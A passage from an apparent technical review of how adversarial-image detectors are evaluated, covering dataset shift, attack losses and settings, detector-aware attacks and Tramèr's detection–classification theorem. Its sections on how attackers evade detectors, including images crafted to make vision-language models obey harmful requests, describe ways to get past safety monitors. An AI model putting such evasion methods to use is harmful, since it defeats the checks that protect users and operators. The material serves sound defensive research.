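Texture makes detection much harder, even for a detector trained on textured images. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the errors for sharpened images correspond to d′ values of about 1.1 and 3.0, or AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.98. Under the linear model, lowering d′ from 3.0 to 1.1 would require cutting the perturbation budget by a factor of about 2.7.

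Processing had an even larger effect. On textured images, replacing sharpening with noise removal reduced the error from 29.3% to 3.4%. In another test, on iPad photographs, the error ranged from 0.3% to 19.5% depending on the settings of the software that converted the sensor's data into a picture.

Texture may have a smaller effect for adversarial attacks, because J-UNIWARD, the hiding method in these tests, is designed to put most of its changes in textured areas, while FGSM and PGD alter the whole picture. The effect should still be in the same direction for detectors that look for noise in the pixels. Detectors that use a classifier's internal activations may behave differently, and steganalysis offers little guidance about them.

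#### Training on one kind of image and testing on another

The results so far come from detectors trained and tested on the same kind of image. Errors rose when the two kinds differed. With sharpened images, a detector trained on smooth photographs had an error of 40.9% on textured ones, compared with 29.3% for one trained on textured photographs. The reverse mismatch raised the error on smooth images less, from 7.0% to 13.2%.

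The camera also affected detection error. A detector trained on photographs from a Nikon D610 had an error of 1.6% on that camera's pictures and 44.3% on pictures from a Canon 500D, which were noisier because the Canon was set to a much higher sensitivity. Training on the Canon's own pictures gave an error of 16.8%, so part of the gap came from the pictures themselves and part from the mismatch between training and test cameras. A detector trained on a mixture of five cameras, with no more training images than the others, had an error of 20.4% on the Canon. *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024) likewise reports that hidden messages are harder to detect in noisy images and that detectors fail on real-world images from unknown sources.

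Compression can be part of such a mismatch. Giboulot and colleagues recall a detection contest whose organisers added test photographs from a camera missing from the training set. Performance dropped sharply on those pictures. Many people attributed the drop to the camera, but the pictures had also been JPEG-compressed twice, while the rest had been compressed once. In *Steganalysis into the Wild*, Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas had earlier found that JPEG settings and other processing could dramatically raise or lower detection.

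Changing the image source can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In *IStego100K*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained the detectors DCTR and GFR on photographs from the website Unsplash, then tested both on 8,104 more images from the same site and on 11,809 everyday pictures from the phones of more than 30 people. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

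| Detector | Accuracy, Unsplash | Accuracy, phones | False positive rate, Unsplash | False positive rate, phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCTR | 71.3% | 57.0% | 15% | 56% |
| GFR | 66.3% | 59.1% | 25% | 30% |

DCTR is better than GFR on Unsplash pictures but worse on phone pictures. The tests were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain this. Much of DCTR's decline on phone pictures comes from false alarms on unaltered pictures, which nearly quadrupled. The two sets of pictures differed in both compression and content, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

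### Adversarial detectors on new datasets

Adversarial detectors show the same shift in clean scores. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tested detectors that protect vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The researchers used two collections of everyday images, NIPS17 and LLaVA, and one of medical images, developing each detector on one collection and testing it on another. The threshold was meant to flag 2% of clean images.

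The paper's own detector, SAEgis, identifies internal features of the model that are more active on attacked images than on clean ones, then counts how many of them are active in a new image. Its best version combines counts from three layers. A simpler "dense" detector compares the model's activations with their averages for clean and attacked images. PIP asks the model an irrelevant question about the image and examines where its attention goes.

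Each test used 100 clean images and 100 attacked ones, so the exact counts can be calculated from precision and recall. These are the results for M-Attack, a recent attack on vision-language models.

| Developed on → tested on | Dense: false alarms | Dense: caught | PIP: false alarms | PIP: caught | SAEgis: false alarms | SAEgis: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 → medical | 0 | 68 | 2 | 88 | 1 | 90 |
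| LLaVA → medical | 26 | 88 | 2 | 86 | 3 | 91 |
| Medical → NIPS17 | 97 | 100 | 2 | 57 | 19 | 100 |
| Medical → LLaVA | 100 | 100 | 2 | 34 | 10 | 99 |

The dense detector, PIP and SAEgis all did well when tested on the collection they had been developed on, with an average precision of about 98%. They did worse on a different collection. When developed on medical images, the dense detector flagged every clean image in LLaVA, while PIP kept its false alarms at 2 but missed two-thirds of the attacks. SAEgis did much better than either, but raised 10 or 19 false alarms on everyday images instead of the intended 2.

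Some of these failures may be easy to fix. If a new collection raises the scores of clean and attacked images by the same amount, a new threshold, which can be set using only clean images, restores performance. If the scores of the two groups overlap more than before, no threshold will restore it. The paper shows examples of both problems. They can be distinguished by measuring AUROC, since only the second problem lowers it.

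Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, report results on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but they trained and tested on the same dataset each time. This shows that the method can work on different kinds of images if developers have examples of each, but not that a detector trained on one dataset will work on another. Part of the score measures how far an image departs from the average of clean training images, so a detector moved to a new dataset might well raise false alarms.

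### Random, stratified and hand-picked samples

A random sample is the best default because its results apply to the whole collection and its sampling error is easy to calculate. The researcher should draw it before seeing any detection scores. However, a random sample contains few examples of rare kinds of image. If 3% of a collection consists of night scenes with large black areas, a sample of 1,000 images will include only about 30.

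To draw a stratified sample, the researcher divides the collection into groups, such as levels of texture or classifier confidence, and samples at random within each one. This is useful mainly because the researcher can take extra images from a rare group and report its results separately. It makes the overall estimate only slightly more precise. For PGD from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, splitting Ozbulak and colleagues' images into the tenth classified most confidently, the tenth classified least confidently and the rest, and sampling each in proportion to its size, would reduce the standard error by about 7%.

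When a test set oversamples some groups, the results need to be weighted by each group's true share. In that example, the transfer rates for the three groups are 5.4%, 73.2% and 24.8%, and their true shares are 10%, 10% and 80%. A researcher who drew equal numbers from each group and took a plain average would report 34.5%. Weighting by the true shares gives the correct figure, 27.7%.

Ozbulak and colleagues instead suggest dropping the images with the highest and lowest confidence ratios. This reduced the largest gap between draws from 12.5 to 7.6 points. But unlike stratifying, it removes fragile images, which an attacker might choose on purpose, and highly confident ones, which are common in practice.

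Researchers can't reliably estimate average performance from hand-picked images, because nobody knows how the choice affected the result. People tend to pick sharp, well-lit photographs of one obvious object, and a classifier is probably more confident than usual about those.

Deliberately chosen test images are useful for finding failures. Someone testing a noise-based detector could collect clean photographs of gravel, fur, rain and dark rooms, along with screenshots and heavily compressed pictures. If the detector flags half the gravel photographs, its developers have found a failure that a random sample might have missed, though the result doesn't measure how often users will see a false alarm.

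## Choosing the attacks and their settings at a fixed budget

Two attacks with the same perturbation budget can differ greatly in how badly they mislead a model and how easy they are to detect, because the budget limits only how far an attack may move each pixel value. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, compared PGD with random noise of the same maximum size. PGD lowered the detectors' AUROC by 65% to 87% of its clean value, depending on the settings, while noise lowered it by 10% to 16%.

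Attacks that fool a classifier equally often can leave different traces. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) trained a detector on BIM and tested it on five attacks at 16/255, all of which fooled the classifier on every image. The table gives detection rates in per cent, at false positive rates of 1.4% on ImageNet and 1.1% on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
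|---|---|---|
| BIM | 91.6 | 79.2 |
| PGD | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| MIM | 81.2 | 84.5 |
| APGD | 61.7 | 78.8 |
| AutoAttack | 61.5 | 78.4 |

MIM is another name for MI-FGSM. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack runs first, which explains why the last two rows nearly match. On ImageNet, the detection rate varies by 30 points across attacks at the same budget. The ranking of attacks also depends on the dataset. MIM is the easiest attack to detect on CIFAR-10 but is harder to detect than BIM and PGD on ImageNet.

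### Steps, step size and starting point

Zhou and Patel's detector starts a new BIM attack from the image under test and measures how much the classifier's gradient changes direction along the way. The direction changes a lot at first on a clean image but less on an attacked one, because the new attack continues the old one into a region where the classifier behaves almost linearly. This difference appears only if the old attack took many steps, so an attacker who takes fewer steps at the same ε gets a lower detection score.

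*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) found that more iterations also made Carlini-Wagner attacks easier to separate from clean images. Its detector attacks the image a second time and measures how far the second attack moves it. A Carlini-Wagner attack that runs to completion ends almost exactly on a decision boundary, so the second attack needs only a tiny change.

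Extra steps can make an attack harder to detect for a detector that looks for noise in the pixels. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, while PGD with many small steps changes some values by less. This is probably why, in Corbino's experiment, 20 steps of PGD raised the peppers photograph's score much less than FGSM did.

Step size matters because a step that is too large overshoots. With 10 steps at 8/255, PGD in *RAID* lowered the average AUROC by 64.8% with a step size of 0.01, by 57.6% with 0.03 and by 40.1% with 0.05. A step of 0.05 is nearly 13 pixel levels, which exceeds the budget of 8. Such steps move pixel values from one side of the allowed range to the other, so they can mislead the model less while still leaving a lot of noise that a pixel-based detector can find. At 16/255, the best step size was 0.03.

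An attack whose steps are too small may never reach the perturbation budget. *A Few Large Shifts* avoided this at a budget of 8/255 by taking 50 steps of 0.002, which add up to about three times the budget.

BIM differs from PGD mainly in having no random start. In Zhou and Patel's results, this difference changed detection by 6 points on ImageNet and by 2 points in the opposite direction on CIFAR-10. The random start matters more for some losses, such as one that measures how far the prediction has moved from the original. That loss has zero gradient at the source image, so FGSM and BIM have no direction to follow on the first step.

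A study that runs an attack several times on each image also needs a rule for which adversarial example to keep. Keeping the one with the highest loss favours confident mistakes, while keeping the first one that fools the classifier includes images that are only narrowly misclassified. The two rules can produce different detection scores from the same runs.

### Loss, target and confidence

PGD with cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. A loss that favors an undecided prediction instead leaves the image near a decision boundary, possibly with the same ε. The choice of loss can also let an attack evade a particular detector. Zhou and Patel's detector continues the attack with cross-entropy and looks for a trace that depends on the original attack having used the same loss.

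Whether the attack is targeted matters for a similar reason. Zhou and Patel observed that untargeted attacks like PGD tend to make the correct label the least likely, and their detector treats the least likely label as the correct one when it starts its second attack. A targeted attack raises the probability of one chosen label and may leave the correct label as the next most likely, so the detector's second attack can move in an unrelated direction. The choice of target also matters because changing the label from cat to dog usually takes a smaller perturbation than changing it from cat to truck. At a fixed budget, an attack aimed at a distant label may only just succeed.

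The confidence setting, κ, is the lead that the Carlini-Wagner attack demands for the wrong label. The attack's penalty for an altered image x′ is

max(F(x′)ₜ − maxⱼ≠ₜ F(x′)ⱼ + κ, 0),

where F gives the logits and t is the correct label. The penalty reaches zero only when some wrong label leads by κ. The next table shows what this does to the entropy of the prediction, a common detection score, when two labels share all the probability.

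| Lead of the wrong label | Its probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.040 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

If the correct label leads by 5 on a typical clean photograph, an attack that stops when the wrong label leads by 2 looks suspiciously uncertain, while one that continues until it leads by 10 looks less suspicious than the original. Both attacks could fit within the same budget.

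*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) measured how an attack's confidence setting affects LID, a detector that estimates how many dimensions the activations of neighbouring images span around the test image. At a confidence of zero on CIFAR-10, LID detected about 89% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. Detection tended to drop sharply as the confidence rose, especially at 20 and 30, even with a detector trained at the same confidence. Training on a mixture of five confidence levels gave worse results, with detection rates below 45% for every attack.

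Several other detectors have the same weakness. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) masked each part of an image in turn and measured how much the probability of the chosen label fell. These drops were more spread out for attacked images near a decision boundary, but the difference became unreliable when the attacks had mixed confidence levels. They fixed this by taking the same measurements in the classifier's middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remained even when the final answer was confident.

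*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at confidences of 0, 6, 14 and 22 and featured the results at 0, because the smallest change should be the hardest to detect. That makes sense for a detector that looks for noise, but given the results above, confidence 0 would be one of the easiest settings for LID.

### When a stronger attack is easier to detect

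In Metzen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacks that lowered the classifier's accuracy the most were also fairly easy to detect. Detector accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%.

One reason is that an attack only has to move an image slightly past the classifier's decision boundary to get a wrong label. Moving it further makes the classifier more confident in the error, but also shifts the internal activations further from those of clean images. An attack that stops just past the boundary changes the activations less, which helps explain why most of Lorenz and colleagues' detectors did little better than chance against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

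The rule fails for detectors that measure closeness to a decision boundary, since stopping an attack early leaves the image near one. It can also fail when a strong attack makes an image resemble a typical member of the wrong class. In *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021), the detector's score against PGD fell from 68% at a budget of 0.2 to 59% at 0.4, although the classifier was already wrong on every image at 0.2. The paper attributes the drop to large perturbations making the attacked images' internal features indistinguishable from those of the training data.

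### MEAD: five detectors and four losses

Granese and colleagues designed *MEAD* to find out how much a detector's results depend on knowing the attack. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST, using four losses:

- Cross-entropy grows as the correct label becomes less likely.
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence grows as the prediction moves away from the one for the source image.
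- Fisher-Rao distance measures the same movement with a different formula.
- Gini impurity grows as the classifier spreads its probability more evenly over the labels.

They ran PGD with each loss at seven L1 budgets from 5 to 40 and seven L2 budgets from 0.125 to 2. Under L∞, they ran FGSM, BIM and PGD at six budgets from about 8/255 to 128/255. They also included DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, Square Attack, HopSkipJump (which estimates the gradient from queries) and an attack that slightly rotates and shifts the image.

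Granese and colleagues trained the three supervised detectors (NSS, LID and KD-BU) on PGD at a single L∞ budget of about 8/255. KD-BU combines the density of training images around an image's activations with a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. The other two detectors were unsupervised. Feature squeezing simplifies the image and checks how much the prediction changes, and MagNet uses reconstruction errors and changes in the prediction.

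*MEAD* groups the attacks by norm and budget and discards those that fail to fool the classifier. An image counts as detected only if the detector catches every remaining attack on it in the group. This is equivalent to giving each source image the lowest detection score among its attacked copies that fool the classifier. Clean images count in the usual way.

The table gives AUROC in per cent on CIFAR-10, averaged over the seven L1 budgets.

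| Detector | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher-Rao | Gini | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| NSS | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 62.9 |
| KD-BU | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 50.9 |
| LID | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 88.9 | 50.8 |
| MagNet | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

With the same classifier, budgets and attack algorithm, a study would rank feature squeezing far ahead of LID if it used only cross-entropy attacks, and far behind if it used only Gini attacks. The false positive rates differ even more. At an L2 budget of 2, to catch 95% of attacks, feature squeezing had to flag 3.6% of clean images for KL and 68% for Gini.

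Feature squeezing probably detects Gini attacks poorly because they spread the classifier's prediction over several labels. Simplifying an image can change the prediction a lot if it overturns a confident wrong answer, but there is less room for a large change when the prediction is already spread out.

The losses also differ in how often they succeed. At an L1 budget of 40, cross-entropy fooled the classifier on 95% of images, Gini on 70%, KL on 62% and Fisher-Rao on 54%.

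#### How the joint rule lowers the numbers

LID's average never falls below 69 against a single loss, but it falls to 51 under the joint rule. The rule lowers scores most for detectors that miss different images under different losses. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the images from each of four attacks. If it misses the same images every time, it still scores 90% under the joint rule. If the misses are independent, it scores 0.9⁴, or 66%, and if they never overlap, 60%.

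Adding attacks lowers the result further. With twelve attacks and independent misses, the detector would catch only 28%. Each L∞ group in *MEAD* contains 12 or 13 attacks, while each L1 group contains four. Granese and colleagues point out that this makes L∞ attacks look harder to detect, so the joint results for the two norms aren't directly comparable.

An AUROC of 50 also no longer corresponds to guessing. If a detector gave every image a random score, the lowest of four scores would exceed a clean image's score only one time in five, giving an AUROC of 20. KD-BU's joint average of 36.8 under L∞ therefore doesn't mean it does worse than guessing on individual attacks, and its averages against the single losses were between 53.7 and 68.1.

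Averaged over all the groups, NSS scored highest on CIFAR-10 under the joint rule (71.8), followed by feature squeezing (66.4), MagNet (64.6), LID (64.0) and KD-BU (53.0). On MNIST, MagNet scored highest (93.4), followed by NSS (90.7), LID (85.4), feature squeezing (72.8) and KD-BU (51.5).

#### How a single attack can score worse than all of them

Feature squeezing scores 73.5 against Gini alone and 75.4 under the joint rule, even though catching every attack should be harder than catching one. *MEAD* explains that the two scores cover different images because failed attacks are excluded.

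Suppose a Gini attack fools the classifier on 70 of 100 images and the detector catches 42 of them, or 60%. A cross-entropy attack fools the classifier on all 100, and the detector catches every one. Under the joint rule, the 42 images count as detected. The 30 images on which the Gini attack failed also count, because only the cross-entropy attack succeeded on them, so the joint detection rate is 72%.

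On a fixed set of images on which every attack succeeds, the joint result can't exceed the worst result for a single attack. To get a true lower limit, a study should compare the attacks on such a set.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

The supervised detectors in *MEAD* did much worse than in the papers that introduced them, and Granese and colleagues attribute this to training on only one kind of attack. They illustrated this with 600 artificial data points and a simple classifier. A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks fell from 71% accuracy on those attacks to 62% on Gini attacks, and one trained on Gini attacks fell from 87% to 63% on cross-entropy. A detector trained on both reached 66% on cross-entropy and 80% on Gini. They chose each attack's budget to bring the classifier's accuracy down to 50%, which gave 1.2 for cross-entropy and 5 for Gini.

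Attack strength only partly predicts whether a detector trained on one attack will recognise another, so the kind of trace an attack leaves must matter too. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* varied PGD's steps, step size and budget, and found that detectors trained on weak attacks recognised strong ones, but detectors trained on strong attacks often failed to recognise weak ones. But Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on DeepFool, which makes very small changes, transferred poorly to other attacks, while those trained on iterative attacks did fairly well on DeepFool.

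#### FeatureLens

Yang and colleagues trained their 2025 detector, FeatureLens, on adversarial images from FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner or the ready-made DAmageNet collection, and then tested it on all four. Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.9% when the training and test attacks matched, and between 86.2% and 99.6% when they didn't.

The lowest result came from a version that used a small neural network, trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUROC was 99.2%, so it ranked the images well but its threshold was poorly placed. If the scores for clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold could give an accuracy of about 95% at that AUROC.

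The main text gives no budgets for FGSM or PGD, so switching attacks may also have changed the budget. A separate test varied the budget, using images designed to make vision-language models obey harmful requests. Accuracy rose from 86.8% at 16/255 to 94.8% at 64/255, and to 98.2% with no limit.

#### NeuroTrace

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) represent the classifier's activity on each image as a graph of active units and the connections between them. They trained a detector on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tested it on attacks that only query the classifier, then did the reverse. All the CIFAR-10 attacks had a perturbation limit of 0.3, so the budget stayed the same when the type of attack changed.

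Accuracy was 98.3% on each of the three query attacks. In the other direction, it was 100% on FGSM and AutoAttack's APGD, and 96.7% on PGD. These percentages fit a test of 30 clean and 30 attacked images. On PGD, the detector would then have caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. Even with no false alarms on 30 clean images, the true false positive rate could be almost 10%.

A limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Ben Hmida and Khan call it a relatively strong perturbation, chosen as a stress test. But large changes may make the test easier for a detector, and the experiment can't show whether the transfer would hold at 8/255.

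#### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a vision-language model to compare an image with 70 general text prompts, reduce the similarities to 43 numbers, and train a small network on them. The table gives AUROC in per cent for one of their models on CIFAR-10.

| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Flow | 99.9 | 96.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 98.6 | 95.1 |
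| Carlini-Wagner | 99.6 | 90.4 |

Across three datasets and three models, the detectors trained on PGD scored between 90.1 and 99.8 on other attacks. PGD, MI-FGSM and AutoAttack all had a budget of 0.04 on CIFAR-10, so comparing them changes only the attack. Carlini-Wagner had no budget and used a confidence of 10. Flow bends the image, so its budget of 0.04 limits how far pixels shift rather than how much their values change. The 9-point drop for Carlini-Wagner could therefore come from the kind of attack, the size of its perturbations or its confidence setting.

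The label "AutoAttack" needs care here too. On Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the standard version with a simpler iterative attack of 20 steps.

The AUROC of their simplest baseline, which uses only the probability of the top label, varied far more. With the same model on CIFAR-10, it was 94.4 for AutoAttack and 70.4 for Carlini-Wagner.

#### Changing the attack and the budget separately

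In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of eight training attacks and eight test attacks on photographs of faces, at both 5/255 and 10/255. When they trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM, an attack meant to hide a person's identity from face recognition, the average F1 for clean and attacked images was 84.4 at 5/255 and 98.8 at 10/255. For TI-FGSM, which was also not used in training, it was 94.4 at 5/255 and 93.9 at 10/255.

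TIPIM was by far the harder attack to detect at a budget of 5/255 but the easier one at 10/255, so testing only at the larger budget would have missed the detector's biggest weakness.

The test attack can also affect which detector scores higher. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained its detector on FGSM and PGD and reports that it consistently beats earlier methods on unseen attacks. The detector was 97.5% accurate on Carlini-Wagner, compared with 90% for feature squeezing, but on Square Attack it was 93.5% accurate, compared with 94.5% for feature squeezing. The Square Attack gap is too small to show which detector is better, because the figures are consistent with a test of 200 images, where one percentage point is two images.

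### Worst case or average

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), which studies text, tracks both a detector's average accuracy over many attacks and its worst result on any single attack. It warns that training can raise the average by improving results on common attacks even as results on rare ones get worse.

Averaging detection rates across attacks requires a weight for each attack, and Zhou and Patel propose using the probability that the attack occurs. With their ImageNet results at 16/255, equal weights give an average of 76%. The detector would catch 89% of attacks if 90% were BIM and 10% AutoAttack, and 65% if those shares were reversed. Someone with good records of past attacks could calculate a useful average this way, provided that attackers don't change their methods in response to the detector.

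An opponent who can choose the attack would always use AutoAttack, so the relevant detection rate would be 61.5%. An average that weights all attacks equally is a poor estimate of detection against such an opponent, particularly when the test attacks resemble one another. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) trained a detector on PGD at 8/255 and tested it on eleven combinations of attack and settings, with an average score of 96.5. Six of the eleven were versions of FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack, which are closely related to the training attack. The worst score was 84.1, on EAD, an attack related to Carlini-Wagner that is also designed to keep the L1 norm of the perturbation small.

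Worst-case results also depend on which attacks a study tests. On a fixed set of images, adding an attack can lower the worst result but never raise it, so a study that tests more attacks may report a lower worst-case result for an equally good detector.

The worst case also depends on whether the opponent can choose a different loss for each image. An opponent who uses one loss on every image would limit LID to an average AUROC of 69.1 in the L1 tests. One who can pick the best loss for each image would lower that to 50.8, the figure under the joint rule. This second opponent needs a private way to check which of an image's four attacked versions escapes detection, such as a stolen copy of the detector, because submitting all four to the real system would set off alarms for the ones it catches.

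Neither figure includes the chance that an attack fails to fool the classifier. At an L1 budget of 5, cross-entropy succeeded on 45% of images in *MEAD* and Gini on 27%, so an opponent might prefer cross-entropy even if a detector caught it somewhat more often. The attack success rate under detection accounts for both fooling the classifier and evading the detector. If it is calculated for each attack at the same false positive rate, readers can take the highest value for an opponent who can choose the attack, or apply their own weights for a known mix of attacks.

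## Testing with attacks that take the detector into account

Most of the attacks described so far are designed only to fool the classifier, so a larger budget usually makes them easier to detect. A detector-aware attack is also designed to keep the detection score low. A larger budget allows more perturbations that do both, so it can make these attacks harder to detect.

Suppose a photograph's label first changes when an attacker alters it by 2/255. With a budget of exactly 2/255, very few changes fool the classifier, so the attacker has to accept whatever detection scores they produce. With a budget of 8/255, many more changes work, and some of them may give the image a normal detection score.

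The best possible detector-aware attack against a given detector can't get worse as the budget grows, because a budget of 8/255 permits every change that 1/255 permits. Ordinary AutoAttack did far better at 1/255 than at 8/255 against one of Lorenz and colleagues' detectors, but an opponent with a budget of 8/255 could still limit its changes to 1/255. If a detector-aware attack succeeds less often at larger budgets, with the same images and detector, the attack is too weak.

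### What happens as the budget grows

One full sweep comes from a detector for graph data, not images. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, look for fraudulent accounts in networks by checking how well each account's attributes match those of its neighbours. Against four attacks made without access to the detector's internals, the AUROC was at least 0.96. They then gave the attacker full access and raised the budget from 0.01 to 0.5. (This budget applies to account data, so it isn't comparable with a pixel budget.)

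On a network of Ethereum accounts, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.66. On a network of Reddit users, it fell to 0.42 at a budget of 0.1 and to 0.07 at 0.5, where a fraudulent account nearly always looked more normal than a legitimate one. Bayram and Cordy say the AUROC fell faster on Reddit because each account has 73 attributes to alter, compared with 38 for Ethereum, and because Reddit users resemble their neighbours more closely, which makes the score more sensitive to small coordinated changes.

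Detectors of AI-generated images also get worse as the perturbation budget grows. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested three detectors that rely on how accurately an image generator's own network can reconstruct an image. Their AUROC generally dropped to 0.5 or below by the time the budget reached 3/255 or 4/255. In *RAID*, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the loss of AUROC from 65% to 79%. These attackers have an easier task because they only need to fool a detector, not a separate classifier as well.

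*A Few Large Shifts* reports results for a detector-aware attack on CIFAR-10 at two perturbation budgets. The table compares the paper's combined score with two earlier detectors, BEYOND, which uses a separate pretrained network to compare an image with altered copies of itself, and DLA, which analyses the classifier's internal layers. It shows the attack's success rate with detection in place, at a false positive rate of 5%.

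| Detector | Budget 0.01 (about 2.5/255) | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 24.6% | 66.3% |
| BEYOND | 11.6% | 86.2% |
| DLA | 37.4% | 100% |

All three detectors do worse at the larger budget, and a different detector does best there. BEYOND is 13 points better than the combined score at a budget of 0.01 and 20 points worse at 8/255.

A second detector-aware attack, aimed directly at the combined score, succeeded on 77% to 79% of images at 8/255, so even the figure of 66.3% was too favourable to the detector. With the same budget, dataset and false positive rate, an ordinary attack that queried only the classifier succeeded on 2.4%. The detector's AUROC of about 96% to 99.99% against ordinary attacks did not reveal this weakness.

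In the same paper, the small changes that most increased the classifier's error also tended to raise the Recovery Testing score on 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images. Fooling the classifier therefore conflicts with evading that part of the detector, and a larger budget leaves more room to do both. This may help explain why small budgets restrict a detector-aware attacker.

### Old scores and a detector trained for the purpose

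In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, to judge whether the classifier's label is plausible, and included detector-aware attacks in its training. They tested it at only one L∞ budget, 8/255, so their results don't show how detection changes with the budget. The next table compares the verifier with four older kinds of score on CIFAR-10. A separate attack targeted each one, and the thresholds flagged about 5% of clean images.

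| Detection score | AUROC | Successful attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 57.2% |
| Simple classifier trained on internal activations | 3.0% | 98.0% |
| Probability of the top label | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Energy, calculated from all the logits | 1.9% | 99.3% |
| Distance of activations from the class average | 0.6% | 100% |

The four older scores rank nearly every attacked image as less suspicious than nearly every clean one. In the same researchers' study of response profiles, which used different models, the probability of the top label had an AUROC of 94.4% against ordinary AutoAttack.

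The verifier does much better but still accepts more than half of successful attacks. Its advantage comes from training on detector-aware attacks; without that training, its AUROC fell from 82% to 1%. The protection also depends on the kind of perturbation. After training only on L∞ attacks, the verifier accepted 96% of successful attacks under an L2 budget of 3.0.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* showed in 2017 that attackers could evade all ten detectors it examined. It also found that the most obvious detector-aware attack often made a detector look much more robust than it was. When a detector does well against such an attack, the detector may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the experiment alone may not show which.

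### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) presents a way to judge such results without designing a better attack. It treats the classifier and detector as one system, a detector-classifier, which either labels an image or rejects it.

The system is robust on a source image at distance ε if it accepts the image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy within ε. Its robust detection accuracy is the share of source images on which it is robust. A system that rejects everything scores zero because it never accepts a source image.

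The theorem turns this system into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2. Given an image, the new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector-classifier and returns the label if the system accepts the image.
2. If the system rejects the image, it searches every image within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and returns that image's label.
3. If it finds none, it guesses.

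Suppose an attacker has moved a source image by at most ε/2, and the detector-classifier is robust at ε on that source. If the system accepts the attacked image, its label must be right, because the image is within ε of the source. If the system rejects it, the search must find an accepted image, because the system accepts the source, which lies within ε/2 of the attacked image.

The search may find another accepted image before it finds the source, but the system will still label that image correctly. The image is within ε/2 of the attacked image, which is within ε/2 of the source, so it is at most ε from the source. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance.

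Suppose ε is 8 levels and a pixel's original value is 120. An attack of half that size can raise the value to 124. A search 4 levels either way covers 120 to 128, which includes the original and never goes more than 8 levels from it. If the attack had raised the value to 126, the search would have to reach 6 levels to include the original. It would then also cover values from 129 to 132, which are more than 8 levels from the original and so outside the detector-classifier's robustness guarantee.

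Since the argument applies to each image separately, the new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the original system's robust detection accuracy at ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, and by a similar argument, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves a source image by ε, the point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels that midpoint correctly. If the detector accepts the attacked image, the classifier must give it the same label as the midpoint, which is the correct label. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

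### Using the theorem to check a claim

The theorem implies that a claim of robust detection at 8/255 is also a claim of robust classification at 4/255. Researchers have tested robust classifiers more thoroughly than robust detectors, so the second claim is easier to judge.

Most detection studies don't report robust detection accuracy, but three error rates give a lower estimate of what they claim:

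robust detection accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + clean error),

where clean error is the share of unaltered images that the system labels wrongly. Tramèr gives the example of a CIFAR-10 detector with a false positive rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and a clean error of 5% at an L2 budget of 4. Those figures imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier managed 10%.

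For 12 of the 14 published detectors in Tramèr's survey, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known in 2021. The four L∞ claims for CIFAR-10 follow.

| Detector's budget | Claimed robust detection accuracy | Best robust classification at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
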